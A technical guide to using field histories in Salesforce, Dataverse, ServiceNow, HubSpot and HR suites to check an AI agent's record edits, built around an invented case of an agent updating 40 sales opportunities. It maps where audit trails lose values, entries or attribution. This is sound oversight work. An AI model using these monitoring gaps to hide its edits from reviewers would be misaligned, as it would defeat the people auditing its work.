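# Using field histories in CRM, HR and health record systems to check an AI agent's edits

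## How business record systems keep a history of each field

Business record systems are databases of structured information about an organisation's customers, employees, support requests or patients. They include customer relationship management (CRM) systems, human resources (HR) suites, ticketing systems and health record systems. Widely used products for sales, support and personnel work include Salesforce, ServiceNow, Microsoft Dynamics 365, HubSpot, Jira, Zendesk, Workday and SAP SuccessFactors. Systems like these can keep a list of past changes alongside a record's current contents, showing, for instance, that a deal's value changed from 48,000 to 52,000 on a certain morning and which account made the change.

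Administrators use these lists of changes to settle disputes, trace faults and satisfy auditors. Now that companies let AI agents edit records, the lists are also useful for checking the agents' edits. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps to complete a task, such as reading the notes of forty sales calls and updating forty sales records. When it finishes, the agent usually reports what it did. That report can be wrong, so the person checking it needs a separate account of the edits, and the record system's list of changes is often the only one.

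### Records, fields and history entries

A record holds the information about one thing, such as a customer company, a deal, an employee or a ticket. A field is a named slot in that record, such as Amount, Close Date or Job Title. On screen, a record looks like a completed form, with the name of each field beside its current value. When someone saves a new value, it replaces the old one, and the form no longer shows what the field held before.

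A field history is the list of changes to one record's fields, stored by the record system itself. Each change is a history entry, and a complete entry has six parts: the record, the field, the old value, the new value, the time, and the actor, meaning the account that made the change. A tracked field is one for which the system writes these entries. When someone edits an untracked field, the system does not keep the old value.

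Salesforce's *Get Started with Field Audit Trail*, a training unit for administrators, gives the everyday example of finding out why the amount on an opportunity (a deal that a sales team hopes to close) changed yesterday. In a second Salesforce training exercise, *Enable Account Field History Tracking*, a head of support wants to know each week which customers have acquired a support plan, so the administrator tracks only two fields, Has Support Plan and Support Plan Expiration Date. A field history set up this way covers only what someone needed to know at the time, and a person who later uses it to check an agent's edits can see changes only to those fields.

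Vendors arrange the six parts differently. Salesforce's *StandardObjectName History*, a reference page for developers, lists the record's identifier, the field, its data type, the old value and the new value, and each row also carries a user and a time. The system writes a separate row for every field. Yu (2017), in *Salesforce Lightning Reporting and Dashboards*, gives the arithmetic: if a record type has five tracked fields and three of them change in one transaction, Salesforce creates three rows. (A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all.)

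Microsoft Dataverse, the database beneath Dynamics 365, groups field changes into fewer rows. In an older reference to its audit table, Microsoft describes one column that names all the changed fields and another that holds all their old values. Saving six new values at once would thus add six rows in Salesforce but one in Dataverse. Salesforce can also add more than one row per change. According to an older Salesforce reference for the history of customer orders, changing a field that points to another record, such as a person, adds two rows. Anyone who plans to compare the number of history entries with an agent's report has to know how many rows the system adds for each kind of edit.

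### How a field history differs from an agent trace

An agent run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the request or trigger to its end. The invoking user is the person whose request started the run. During the run, the software around the language model usually writes an agent trace, which is a log of the run's calls to the model and to tools. The agent acts on other software through tool calls, such as a request to the CRM to set Amount to 52,000 on an opportunity.

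The trace therefore holds requests, together with whatever replies came back, while the field history holds results. Usually the two agree. Where they part, the difference is informative:

- The CRM rejects a save because a required field is empty. The trace contains a call, and the field history contains no entry.
- An automation inside the CRM reacts to the agent's edit by changing another field. The field history can contain an entry for which the trace has no call.
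- The agent's connection fails after the CRM has saved the edit but before the reply arrives. The trace shows an error, the agent may report a failure, and the record has changed all the same.

Unlike a field history, a trace can include the user's instructions, the documents the agent read and any reasoning it produced, so a reviewer looks there to find out why an amount changed. Field histories list changes, not what was read. Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing* states that Dataverse auditing does not cover retrieve operations, and an organisation that wants a log of what people and programs looked at must turn on a separate feature. If an agent opened the wrong customer's notes and copied a figure from them, the field history will show the figure but not where it came from.

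A field history is independent of the agent's own account because the record system writes the entries without relying on the agent to report its edits. An agent's closing summary comes from the same run as its trace, so it may omit an edit that the agent lost track of. Some vendors have started to mark agents' edits in the entries that the record system writes. Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing*, a company blog post, announced audit events that show the agent, the affected columns and the time.

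### From a saved edit to a line on the record

A system records a change to a field in four stages. It saves the record, compares the old and new values, writes a history entry and displays that entry. Salesforce's *Triggers and Order of Execution* describes the save in detail. The server loads the stored record, applies the incoming values to it, and checks their format and length. It then runs the flows and triggers that the customer has attached to the save. Administrators build flows on screen, and developers write triggers in code. After more checks, the server searches for duplicate records, and can block the save if it finds any. It then saves the record provisionally. More triggers, assignment rules and workflow rules run, and some may change the record again before the server commits the transaction and makes it permanent.

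The value saved in the record can differ from the value the agent sent. Salesforce gives the example of a number field that holds 1. A user changes it to 10, a workflow rule adds one, and the field ends at 11. If an agent had made that edit, its trace would contain a request for 10 and the record would contain 11, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

Microsoft explains that Dataverse adds a history entry only when an update changes the value of a field (a "column" in Microsoft's terms). If an agent sets a deal's Stage to the value it already has, the step appears in the agent's trace but not in the field history. A reviewer comparing the two should expect some harmless gaps like this, especially from agents that resend the whole record to change part of it.

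Systems differ in when they write the history entry. Salesforce explains in a description of its platform's architecture that the system records the old value, the new value and the date of a change asynchronously, in a separate job from the save. ServiceNow, whose uses include IT ticketing, used to work similarly. According to its *Exploring Auditing*, updated on 10 September 2026 for its Brazil release, a background thread wrote the entries, and an entry could be missing if somebody cancelled the transaction at the wrong moment. From the Brazil release on, ServiceNow writes each entry in the same transaction as the change. Customers whose system still has an older property, `glide.db.audit.lazy`, set to True keep the former behaviour, and ServiceNow recommends deleting the property.

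An older ServiceNow history may have gaps that nobody caused, and in Salesforce or Dataverse the entries for a very recent edit may be missing for a while. Microsoft warns that Dataverse entries can appear late because they are kept in a separate log store, but it doesn't say how long the delay can be. A check that starts seconds after an agent run ends may therefore miss entries that appear later.

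Displaying the history is the last stage, and it often needs its own setting. Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* describes how the system stores changes to tracked fields on an account in a history object named AccountHistory and shows them in a list on the account's page. The administrator in the training exercise has to drag that list onto the page layout before anyone can see it. If a user finds no history on a Salesforce record, the entries may still exist, and the page may only be missing the list.

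ServiceNow separates storage from display more sharply. ServiceNow's *Viewing Sys Audit and Audit Relationship Change tables* (12 March 2026) describes a central audit table that holds entries for every audited table in the system. When a user opens a record's history, ServiceNow builds a readable set of lines from that table. A second view, the activity stream, shows field changes alongside comments and work notes on the ticket's form. The stream's contents come from the audit and history tables, according to a ServiceNow handbook on O'Reilly's online learning platform. The stream therefore shows a selection of the stored entries, and administrators choose which fields appear in it.

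### Seven systems side by side

The table compares what a reader finds in each product. "Tracking" here means the writing of history entries for field changes.

| System | What one entry shows | Tracking on by default? | Who may open it | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Field, old value, new value, time, user | No. An administrator turns it on for a record type and then for each field | Users whose page includes the History list, for fields they may read | Undated |
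| ServiceNow | Table, field, record, old value, new value, time, user, and a reason if there is one | Yes for incidents, changes and problems, among other tables | Activity stream: users of the form, for fields they may read. Full list: administrators, according to one user | 10 September 2026 (auditing); 12 March 2026 (audit table); 31 July 2025 (activity stream) |
| Microsoft Dataverse | Changed columns, old and new values, time, user, type of operation | Only once an administrator has turned on auditing for the environment. It must also be on for the table and the column | Users with the View Audit History privilege | Undated |
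| HubSpot | New value, date, source of the change | Apparently yes. The instructions include no set-up step | Users who can open the record, on eligible subscriptions | 16 September 2026 |
| Jira | Field, value before and after for most fields, person, time | Yes | Users who can open the work item | Undated; forum answers of May 2025 and March 2026 |
| Zendesk | For each update to a ticket: changed fields with previous and new values, author, time | Yes | Support staff who can open the ticket | General product behaviour, undated |
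| SAP SuccessFactors | Dated rows: the value and the day from which it applies | Yes for job and pay data | Roles with permission to view history | General product behaviour, undated |

Zendesk and SuccessFactors vary with the customer's plan and configuration, so a reviewer should confirm these points in the account at hand. The Jira row relies on Atlassian's documentation for how edits are recorded and where they appear, and on users' forum answers for what each entry contains. According to Atlassian's *Set up Jira Software Cloud*, edits are recorded without any preparation by the customer, and *View the different types of activity on a work item* places them under a History filter in the item's Activity section. Bill Sheboy, answering a question by arndt_haas (2025) on Atlassian's forum, wrote that the history shows before and after for most field changes, and an answer to Tijoriwalla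 (2026) adds that it shows who made the change and the exact time. The qualifier "most" is supported by Atlassian's help article for the self-hosted edition, *Jira issue history tab is not showing change for some fields*, which covers histories that are missing certain fields.

ServiceNow and Salesforce histories can also differ from one reader to the next.

Two people who open the same record can see different amounts of its history. An older Salesforce reference page, *OpportunityFieldHistory*, notes that an opportunity's history respects field-level security, the settings that hide certain fields from certain users. ServiceNow's *Activity formatter* (31 July 2025) gives the same rule for the activity stream, where users see activity only for fields they may read. In the forum question *Requirement for fulfillers to view "History--> LIST" for a record?* (2023), a customer reported that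 the standard settings let only administrators open the fuller list, although the company's IT analysts wanted it. A reviewer with an ordinary account may therefore see a shortened history, with no sign on the screen that anything is missing.

Dataverse has the opposite problem, because its auditing privileges can't be limited to particular tables, rows or columns. Microsoft explains in a training page that the System Administrator and System Customizer roles have some of these privileges by default, and that an organisation can grant them to others, but any grant applies to all the data. A company therefore can't use them to give a sales manager who is checking an agent's edits access to the histories of deals alone.

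A field's history doesn't always show the old value beside the new one. In HubSpot, a CRM, the history has three columns, Changed to, Date and Source, according to HubSpot's *View a record's property history*. To find the old value, the reader has to look at the next older entry, if it still exists. For an edit by a custom agent, the Source column gives the names of the agent and the person who created it.

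In ServiceNow's audit table, an entry for a field that points to another record, such as Assigned To, contains two long identifiers instead of two names. The table stores dates and times in Coordinated Universal Time, so a deadline of 09:00 in New York appears as 13:00 or 14:00, depending on the season. ServiceNow's *Activity streams* (30 January 2025) cautions that older entries may show a different user name for the same person if the name has changed since.

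When a Dataverse field has a fixed set of choices, its history displays each choice's current label by default. In Microsoft's example, a user selects red in a colour field, an administrator later renames that choice to pink, and the old entry then displays pink. If a sales team renamed its deal stages between an agent's run and the review, the history would show stage names that did not exist when the agent worked. A setting preserves the original label, but Microsoft says that only the environment-wide Audit Summary view then shows it, while the history on the individual record still shows the current one.

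A field history won't show an agent's edits if tracking was off when the agent ran. The Salesforce feature does not record changes made before the day it was turned on, according to Buildout, a software vendor whose help pages explain the feature to its own customers. Microsoft's *Configure auditing* says that anyone can view the auditing configuration in Dataverse and that changes to it appear in the audit history, so a reviewer with access can find out whether somebody switched auditing on or off for a table. The same page warns that a new setting for a table or column has no effect until the administrator publishes it. Someone who turns on auditing just before an agent run but forgets to publish the change will get no entries.

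### Effective dates in HR records

HR suites such as Workday and SAP SuccessFactors also store effective dates, because facts about employment usually apply from a particular date. A promotion agreed in May may take effect in July, and a pay rise approved late may be backdated to the start of the month. For an employee's pay, the system keeps a series of rows, each with a value and an effective date. The row in force on a given day is the latest one whose effective date is on or before that day. The time on a history entry is when the change was entered, which may differ from its effective date.

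Database designers have standard terms for the choice between overwriting an old value and keeping it. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's described them for data warehouses, the databases that companies build for reporting. A "Type 1" update keeps only the current value, while a "Type 2" update inserts a new row each time a value changes, so the earlier value remains in the database. HR suites offer users a similar choice whenever someone finds a mistake.

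For example, an employee has earned 50,000 a year since 1 January. On 10 March an HR officer enters a rise to 53,000, effective 1 March. On 20 March the officer discovers that the agreed figure was 52,000. The officer can either correct the 53,000 row or add a new row that starts on 20 March.

| Effective date | Rows after the entry of 10 March | Rows after a correction on 20 March | Rows if the officer adds a new row instead |
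|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 March | 53,000 | 52,000 | 53,000 |
| 20 March | no row | no row | 52,000 |

After the correction, the dated rows show the pay the employee was entitled to, but no longer contain the wrong figure of 53,000. If payroll ran on 15 March and used that figure, someone who later investigates the overpayment will open the pay history and find 52,000 in force on that day. The system retains the wrong figure only if it also keeps history entries for the dated row itself. One of those entries would show an effective date of 1 March, an old value of 53,000, a new value of 52,000 and an entry date of 20 March.

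Adding a row is suitable for recording a real change in pay, but not for correcting a typing error. It keeps all three figures visible, but the record now wrongly shows the employee earning 53,000 from 1 to 19 March, and a payroll run that uses it will overpay by about 52 for those days.

An agent with permission to edit HR data can choose either, and may choose the wrong one. A reviewer needs both dates to catch the mistake. Filtering the employee's history by the effective date of 1 March finds the row, but finding the run that wrote it requires filtering by the entry date of 10 March. If an agent corrects a row when it should have added one, the dated rows lose a real earlier salary and show no sign of the error. Health record systems have similar corrections, with stricter rules about keeping the original.

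### An example: forty opportunities

An invented case will serve from here on. A company's sales team has let its CRM records fall behind. At the end of a quarter the sales manager asks an AI agent to read the notes of recent calls and bring 40 open opportunities up to date. The manager is the invoking user. The agent works for some minutes and changes the same six fields on every opportunity. For one of them, a renewal with a customer called Northfield, the changes are these:

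| Field | Kind of field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Single choice | Proposal | Negotiation |
| Close Date | Date | 30 June | 15 August |
| Amount | Currency | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| Next Step | Short text | Send revised quote | Legal review of contract |
| Description | Long text | Four paragraphs of background | The same, rewritten to include the last call |
| Competitors | Multiple choice | Acme | Acme, Borealis |

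An agent that edits six fields on each of 40 opportunity records makes 240 changes. It then reports that it updated 40 opportunities from the call notes and that all the changes succeeded.

The manager cannot check this from the opportunities' current values. Northfield's page shows a plausible amount, 52,000, but the manager needs the field history to find out whether it was 48,000 or 62,000 that morning. If every field is tracked and every value has changed, a system that writes one entry per field will hold 240 entries, six on each of 40 separate lists. Dataverse might hold 40 rows if the agent saved each opportunity once, but could hold 240 if the agent saved after changing each field.

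The number may also be lower or higher for reasons unrelated to the agent's honesty. It may be lower because Salesforce excludes some types of field from tracking, including long text and multiple-choice fields such as Description and Competitors in the example. It may be higher because Salesforce keeps, in addition to the general field history, a separate history for opportunities that covers Amount, Probability, Stage and Close Date. CRMs commonly adjust a deal's probability when its stage changes, so 40 changes of Stage may add 40 changes of Probability that the agent neither requested nor mentioned.

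Suppose, finally, that the agent made one real mistake. Two customers have similar names, and it wrote the second one's figures into Northfield's record. Every entry that results is accurate as an entry: the old amount, the new amount, the time and the account are all correct. The reviewer has to notice that 52,000 is the wrong number, and to do that must find the entry, compare it with the call notes, and know how to restore the old amount. For the 40 opportunities, that work comes down to five questions:

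1. Which records changed?
2. What did each field change from, and what did it change to?
3. Who or what made the change?
4. Is the list of changes complete?
5. Can someone put the old values back?

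## Choosing which fields to track, and what untracked fields hide

An administrator has to choose the tracked fields before an agent gets write access, because tracking does not apply retroactively. In many companies, the existing choice was made years ago without agents in mind. In Salesforce's support-plan exercise, the administrator tracked only two account fields. If an agent had permission to edit those two fields and twenty-eight others, its changes to the twenty-eight would produce no history entries.

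### How many fields Salesforce will track

Salesforce's current *Security Guide* sets a limit of 20 tracked fields per object (a type of record, such as an account or an opportunity). A company that pays for Field Audit Trail, an add-on for larger and longer histories, can track up to 200. Older sources, including a superseded Salesforce page and a 2024 article by Doroftei in *Salesforce Field History Tracking*, put the paid limit at 60, so anyone who plans from them will underestimate how many fields the add-on covers.

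Some objects have tighter limits. In Salesforce, business accounts and person accounts (customers who are individuals) share one limit of 20 tracked fields. Tasks and events have a limit of six, and Salesforce cannot track currency or percentage fields on them. A company whose agent logs its calls as tasks can therefore track fewer fields on those tasks than on the opportunities they relate to.

### Fields that Salesforce records without values, or not at all

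Salesforce records changes to some kinds of field in less detail than others. The administrator's set-up page divides fields into two groups, "Track old and new values" and "Track changes only". Multiple-choice fields and large text fields are in the second group, so their history shows who changed the field and when, but not the old or new value.

| Kind of field | What standard tracking records | Example |
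|---|---|---|
| Short text, single choice, date, number | Old value, new value, time, user | Stage, Close Date, Amount, Next Step |
| Text field of more than 255 characters | Time and user only | Description |
| Multiple choice | Time and user only | Competitors |
| Formula, roll-up summary, automatic number | Nothing | A margin that the system works out from price and cost |
| Time of day | Nothing | A delivery slot |
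| Field with the AI Prediction box ticked | Nothing | A predicted score |
| Created By, Last Modified By, Expected Revenue on an opportunity | Nothing | – |

The 255-character rule seems to depend on the size of the field rather than the length of the text in it, so a nine-word note in Description would be treated the same way as four paragraphs. Doroftei shows the effect on an account whose history gives the new value of Industry, a single-choice field, as "Consulting" but has a line for Description with no values.

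The missing histories of calculated fields matter less. A formula field computes its value from other fields, and a roll-up summary counts or totals related records, so an agent cannot edit either directly. Expected Revenue, for example, is the amount multiplied by the probability of winning the deal. If Northfield's amount rose from 48,000 to 52,000 and its probability from 50 to 75 per cent, a reviewer can work out that Expected Revenue rose from 24,000 to 39,000. The reviewer needs the old values of both inputs to do this.

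Paying to track more fields does not recover the missing text. Salesforce lists long text and multiple-choice fields among those that Field Audit Trail cannot track, so the add-on's archive may not contain even the bare "changed" lines. Because the add-on has room for 200 fields, administrators may no longer have to pick and choose which critical data to monitor, as Salesforce claims in its training unit, but they still won't be able to use it to see what an agent did to Description.

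Dataverse, by contrast, can audit all custom and most customizable tables and columns, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also claims in a blog post on agents that Dataverse logs every update by an AI agent. But auditing has to be on for the environment, the table and the column, so this claim is best read as covering only audited columns. If a company masks a sensitive field, such as a bank account number, the mask also applies in the audit log, so a reviewer who finds the entry may be unable to read what the agent wrote.

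Documentation rarely covers every kind of field in a customer's set-up. An administrator can test this in a few minutes by using the agent's account to edit one field of each kind on a test record, then checking which edits appear in the history.

### Changes that automations make after an agent's edit

When an agent's edit sets off a flow or trigger that changes another field, Salesforce records the second change only if the current user has permission to edit what the automation changed. Salesforce's *Security Guide* explains that field history follows the current user's permissions and leaves out changes made in "system context", where an automation runs with the system's own rights. An automation's change to a field that the agent's account can see but not edit may therefore go unrecorded.

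Suppose the agent's account can edit only the six fields in the example, and the company has a flow that clears another field, Discount Approved, whenever somebody changes a deal's amount. The agent raises Northfield's amount, and the flow clears the approval. The history then has an entry for Amount but none for Discount Approved, even if the administrator had chosen to track it. If the sales manager had made the same edit, with permission to edit both fields, the history would have both entries.

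Giving an agent's account as few permissions as possible is a sensible precaution, but it also means that Salesforce records fewer of the changes that automations make in response to the agent's edits. Tasks and events are an exception, because Salesforce records automations' changes to them regardless of the user's permissions and applies permissions only when someone views the history.

If the user does have permission, Salesforce's field history may include values that the database never stored. In Salesforce's example, a user creates a record with the postal code 12345, and a trigger immediately changes it to 94619. The database stores only 94619, but the history gains two entries, one from blank to 12345 and one from 12345 to 94619.

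### Why free text matters more with agents

Companies give agents writing tasks, such as summarising a call or updating a customer's background notes. So much of what an agent writes goes into long text fields, whose values Salesforce doesn't keep in its field history.

Agents also tend to edit such fields in a riskier way than people do. A salesperson with news to add will usually type a line at the top of Description and leave the rest alone. An agent often reads the whole field, writes a new version and saves it over the old one. In doing so, it can drop or alter a sentence from the original without leaving any sign of the change in the finished text.

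Suppose the third paragraph of Description in the Northfield record mentioned that the customer's finance director must sign any contract above 50,000. The agent's rewrite omits that sentence. The agent also raised the amount to 52,000 that morning, so the requirement now applied. The history shows that the agent's account edited Description at 10:14. The new text looks complete and well written, but the reviewer cannot compare it with the old text because Salesforce did not keep it. For an equally serious mistake in Amount, the history would have shown both the old and new values.

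### What the history shows for the forty opportunities

The agent in the example changed six fields on each of 40 opportunities, 240 changes in all. Suppose the administrator tracks Stage, Close Date and Amount with their values, tracks Description and Competitors as far as Salesforce allows, and has never tracked Next Step.

| Fields | Changes made | History entries | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
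| Stage, Close Date, Amount | 120 | 120 | Old and new values |
| Description, Competitors | 80 | 80 | That the field changed, who changed it and when |
| Next Step | 40 | 0 | Nothing |
| All six | 240 | 200 | |

The reviewer can properly check half of the agent's 240 changes against the call notes. For another 80, the history records that a change was made but not the values, and it has no entry for the remaining 40.

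The total of 200 could also mislead, because it leaves out 40 changes to a field that nobody ticked on a set-up page. If the agent correctly reports 240 changes, a reviewer who counts 200 entries could think that 40 saves failed or that the agent exaggerated.

For the 80 entries without values, the current record gives some help. Northfield's Competitors field now contains Acme and Borealis. If the call notes don't mention Borealis, the reviewer may suspect that it belongs in the record of the customer with the similar name. But the history entry would look the same whether the agent added Borealis that morning or a colleague had added it in March and the agent removed a third company.

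### What a missing entry can mean

Suppose the reviewer opens another of the 40 opportunities and finds no entry for Next Step from the time of the agent run. There are several possible reasons:

- The field already held the value that the agent sent, so nothing changed.
- The administrator was not tracking the field when the agent ran.
- Somebody has deleted the entry since.

A history list looks the same in each of these cases because it contains only the entries that exist, with no line reading "not tracked" or "deleted". A late entry, a field the reviewer has no permission to view, or an automation's change in system context would leave the same blank.

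People can delete change history for legitimate reasons. Salesforce lets customers delete field history manually at any time, and deleting a record there also deletes its history, except for any copy already in the Field Audit Trail archive. Nobody can delete individual rows of the Dataverse audit table directly, but Microsoft provides one command that deletes a record's entire change history and another that deletes entries matching a query. The reasons it gives for deleting history include a customer's request and a need to free storage space. If an agent edited a contact and someone deleted that contact's history a week later to meet a privacy request, the contact would look as if nobody had ever changed it.

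A reviewer can often narrow the possibilities by checking other records from the same run. If other opportunities have entries for Next Step, the system was tracking the field, so the blank on this one means either that the value did not change or that an entry no longer exists. If none of the 40 has an entry, the field was probably untracked. The current set-up page is less reliable, since an administrator may have added or removed the field after the run. A copy of the tracked-field list saved on the day of the run avoids this problem.

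### The removal of values from Microsoft Purview

Some organisations read their change histories outside the record system. For example, Dataverse sends audit events to Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools where security teams can search activity from several Microsoft products. These events used to include a field's values before and after a change. From 1 May 2026, new events no longer include them, according to a message to administrators that itelio, an IT company, reposted. Events already in Purview are unchanged.

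Microsoft announced on its deprecations page that Purview would no longer receive old and new field values, for privacy reasons. Monitoring and analytics systems draw on Purview, and personal or business information could leak from any of them that receives these values. Purview still receives the date of a change, the account that made it and the table affected. The values remain in Dataverse, where organisations can retrieve them from the audit tables or through an API.

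For the 40 opportunities, a new Purview event would show that the agent's account had updated the opportunity table that morning, but not that Northfield's amount went from 48,000 to 52,000. Microsoft warns that rules that detect anomalies by comparing old and new values will stop working. For example, a rule that raised an alert whenever an agent cut a deal's amount by more than a fifth would have no values to compare. It might stop raising alerts, and the security team could mistake the lack of alerts for good behaviour.

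The May change was one of several. According to a message on itelio's website, Microsoft would filter the before-and-after values of columns under column-level security, which restricts a column to certain users, from 1 December 2025. According to another message there, organisations could block customer data, such as financial and health details, from the events sent to Purview from 12 June 2026. That message doesn't mention the 1 May removal, and it is unclear why a block would still be needed if the values had already gone. An organisation that relied on the before-and-after values can find out when they stopped by checking its own events from May and June 2026.

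Purview also held a second copy of the values, outside Dataverse. It no longer does this for new changes. Unless an organisation exports the entries itself, anyone with the right to delete audit history in Dataverse can delete the only record of what a field used to contain.

### Finding and closing the gap before a run

The gap is the set of fields that an agent can write and for which the system will not keep values. An administrator can find it before the agent starts:

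1. List every field that the agent can write, using the permissions of the account through which it works. Add any field that an automation changes in response to the agent's edits.
2. Note beside each field whether the system records both values, only the fact of a change, or nothing.
3. For each field without values, start tracking it, remove the agent's permission to write it, or arrange a snapshot, which is a copy of the current values made just before the run.
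4. Save the finished list with the date, so that a reviewer can later tell an untracked field from an unchanged one.

The agent's instructions are a poor basis for the list in step 1. An agent told to update six fields can write to a seventh by mistake if its account has permission. An agent that works through the account of the user who invoked it can write to every field that user can edit, which for a sales manager may be most of the record.

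In the example, Next Step is easy to track. It is a short text field, so Salesforce will record its old and new values as soon as the administrator selects it. With Next Step tracked, the count of 120, 80 and 40 becomes 160 changes that the reviewer can check, 80 without values and none without an entry.

No tracking setting will recover the values of Description and Competitors, so the company has to either limit access to those fields or take a snapshot of them. It could stop the agent from writing to Description and add a 255-character text field for the agent's summary of the latest call. Salesforce would then keep each summary that the agent replaces, and the salesperson's background notes in Description would stay as they were. Somebody would still have to update those notes by hand.

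Taking a snapshot lets the agent still do the whole job. For this run, the snapshot needs only the record identifier, Description and Competitors for each of the 40 opportunities, or 80 field values in a small spreadsheet. Someone other than the agent should export it immediately before the run, since any edit a colleague makes in between will look like the agent's work. That person should keep the copy where the agent cannot write, so that it remains independent of the agent's own account. Without a snapshot, recovering the earlier values is usually slow. Microsoft tells Dataverse administrators that without auditing, the only way to recover a record's earlier values is to restore a backup.

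The 80 history entries without values are much more useful with a snapshot. If the agent strayed beyond its task and rewrote Description on a forty-first opportunity, a snapshot of 40 would not include that opportunity, but its history would still show the edit. Long text fields are therefore worth tracking, even though each takes up one of the 20 places. A company worried about such edits can export the two fields for every opportunity the agent can edit.

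Snapshots create more copies of customers' information, stored where different people can read them. Microsoft cut the Purview events because of this drawback. Whoever makes a snapshot should also decide who may open it and when to delete it.

### The cost of tracking everything

Tracking every field would make this work unnecessary for the fields that a system can record in full, but the obstacles to doing so differ between products. In Salesforce, they are the limit of 20 tracked fields, the price of the add-on and, for tasks and events, speed. Storage is not an obstacle, because Salesforce does not count field history against a customer's data storage limit. Salesforce warns that tracking tasks and events can delay bulk operations, and that each update to an activity's history locks the records the activity belongs to. An agent that logs hundreds of calls in a batch might run into these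 problems. Salesforce suggests that customers consider turning the tracking off if processes are late or fail.

In Dataverse, audit entries count against a customer's allowance of log storage. Microsoft advises customers to think carefully before auditing tables with a high volume of changes, and its blog post describes a report of audit storage by table, with Leads as the example of a table that produces too many entries. Often a few frequently updated columns are responsible. If a program recalculates a score on 40 opportunities every night and the score changes each time, that column adds 14,600 entries a year. Turning off auditing for that column loses little information, provided the agent cannot write to it.

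Tracking more fields does not in itself make an agent's run harder to review, because a field that nobody changes produces no entries. But the history keeps a tracked field's old values after people remove them from the record. A former home address or a note about someone's illness may stay there for as long as the system retains entries, which is a reason to leave a sensitive field untracked if no agent can write to it.

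The fields worth tracking are therefore the ones an agent can edit. If there are more than 20 of them in Salesforce, cutting the agent's permissions is a better first step than buying the add-on, because an agent can't directly change a field it has no right to edit. If the list is still too long, priority should go to fields that money or other people's decisions depend on. For financial firms, Salesforce names account status, ownership and risk rating. Short fields left untracked can go into the same snapshot as the long text.

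## How retention periods and revision caps shorten the history

Even when a system tracks the right fields, it may not keep the entries a reviewer needs to check an agent's edits. Some products delete entries after a set time. HubSpot keeps a fixed number of past values for each field, so it can drop even recent ones. Salesforce's paid add-on keeps old entries indefinitely, but in an archive that users can't open from the record's page.

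### Entries that expire by age

A retention period is how long a system keeps history entries before it archives or deletes them. In Salesforce, standard field history lasts up to 18 months, or up to 24 months through the API (the interface other programs use to request data), according to *Resolving Field Tracking Visibility Issue*, a help page from the software vendor PTC. Salesforce guarantees only 18 months for customers who joined after 1 June 2011, according to CaliberMind's *Field History Limitations*, which repeats a notice from Salesforce. Rows older than 18 months may be incomplete, and Salesforce may delete them at any time.

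Other CRMs keep far less history. Kustomer, a CRM for customer service teams, keeps updates to customer profiles for up to 90 days, according to its *Audit log storage limits*.

Dataverse keeps entries forever unless an administrator chooses a shorter period of up to 24,855 days, or about 68 years. Each entry keeps the retention period in force when Dataverse wrote it. In Microsoft's example, an administrator lengthens the period from 30 days to 90, and existing entries still disappear after 30. An administrator who lengthens the period after discovering an agent's mistake may therefore be too late to save the entries about it. Microsoft also recommends setting the period through the Security page because that option can apply it to existing entries, which seems to conflict with the example. Setting the period before the agent's first run avoids the problem.

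It is also unclear whether different tables can have different retention periods. In its 2025 blog post on auditing, Microsoft told customers that they could set retention by table or process, for example keeping HR entries for seven years and marketing entries for less. The product documentation describes one period for the whole environment and a separate command for deleting a table's entries. A company that finds only the single setting would have to keep everything for seven years and delete the marketing entries itself. It should do this carefully, because Microsoft's *Recover database space by deleting audit logs* warns that nobody can recover a deleted log.

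Dataverse also shortens the text inside an entry, cutting values off at about 5,000 characters and putting three dots where the text stops. If a deal's Description had 7,000 characters and an agent deleted a sentence near the end, the old value in the history would lack that sentence too.

### When someone deletes the record

A deleted Salesforce record's history survives only in the Field Audit Trail archive. By default, Salesforce archives entries after 18 months, so there will usually be no archived copy of the edits from last week's run.

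This matters most when an agent has permission to delete records. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its contacts. The agent copies a phone number into one contact, then decides the contact is a duplicate and deletes it. The history entry for the phone number is deleted along with the contact, so the reviewer has only the agent's own trace of the edit. Dataverse can record the deletion, and an administrator can look for that entry in the Audit Summary view. In Salesforce, a company can avoid the loss by withholding the delete permission and having the agent mark suspected duplicates for a person to remove.

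### Entries that a revision cap pushes out

A revision cap is the largest number of past values that a system keeps for one field of one record. HubSpot's *Export property history*, updated on 11 June 2026, gives a cap of 45 revisions for each property (HubSpot's word for a field) of a contact, and 20 for each property of a company, deal, ticket or custom object. An agent's edits count toward the cap whether it makes them through the API or on screen.

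How long a value stays in the history then depends on how often somebody replaces it:

| How often the agent rewrites the field | Time to use 20 revisions (deal, company, ticket) | Time to use 45 revisions (contact) |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 20 hours | 45 hours |
| Every day | 20 days | 45 days |
| Every working day | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Every week | 20 weeks | 45 weeks |

Suppose a salesperson types "Send revised quote" into a deal's Next Step property at 17:00 on Friday. An agent then rewrites the property every hour from 18:00, changing the wording slightly each time, and saves its twentieth version at 13:00 on Saturday. If HubSpot drops the oldest revision first, the history now contains only the agent's versions, and nobody can use it on Monday to find out what the salesperson wrote.

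HubSpot probably drops the oldest revision first, but it does not say so, and it does not say whether writing the same value again counts as a revision. The second point could matter a lot for an agent that resends the whole record every hour. If identical values count, the agent will push old values out of the history of every property it sends, including properties whose values haven't changed. An administrator can test both points on a spare deal by writing the numbers 1 to 21 into a property through the agent's connection, then exporting the history to see which number is missing. Sending 21 several more times and exporting the history again will show whether repeated values count.

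A cap does the most damage when an agent malfunctions. Suppose an agent sets a deal's stage to Negotiation, a workflow sets it back to Proposal, and the agent sets it to Negotiation again. If this cycle repeats every minute, it produces 20 changes in ten minutes, enough to fill a history capped at 20 revisions. The reviewer will see the loop but not the deal's stage before it began. A retention period would have kept that value for months, however many changes followed.

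Companies can slow the loss by having the agent read a field first and write only if the value differs. They can also give a frequently updated summary its own property, separate from anything a person types. Where neither is practical, someone can export the property's history at intervals shorter than the times in the table. The export requires permission to export CRM data and to edit all records of that type, so a sales manager may have to ask an administrator for it. HubSpot has a separate tool for bulk restores, but it reaches back only 14 days.

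### An archive that the sales manager cannot open

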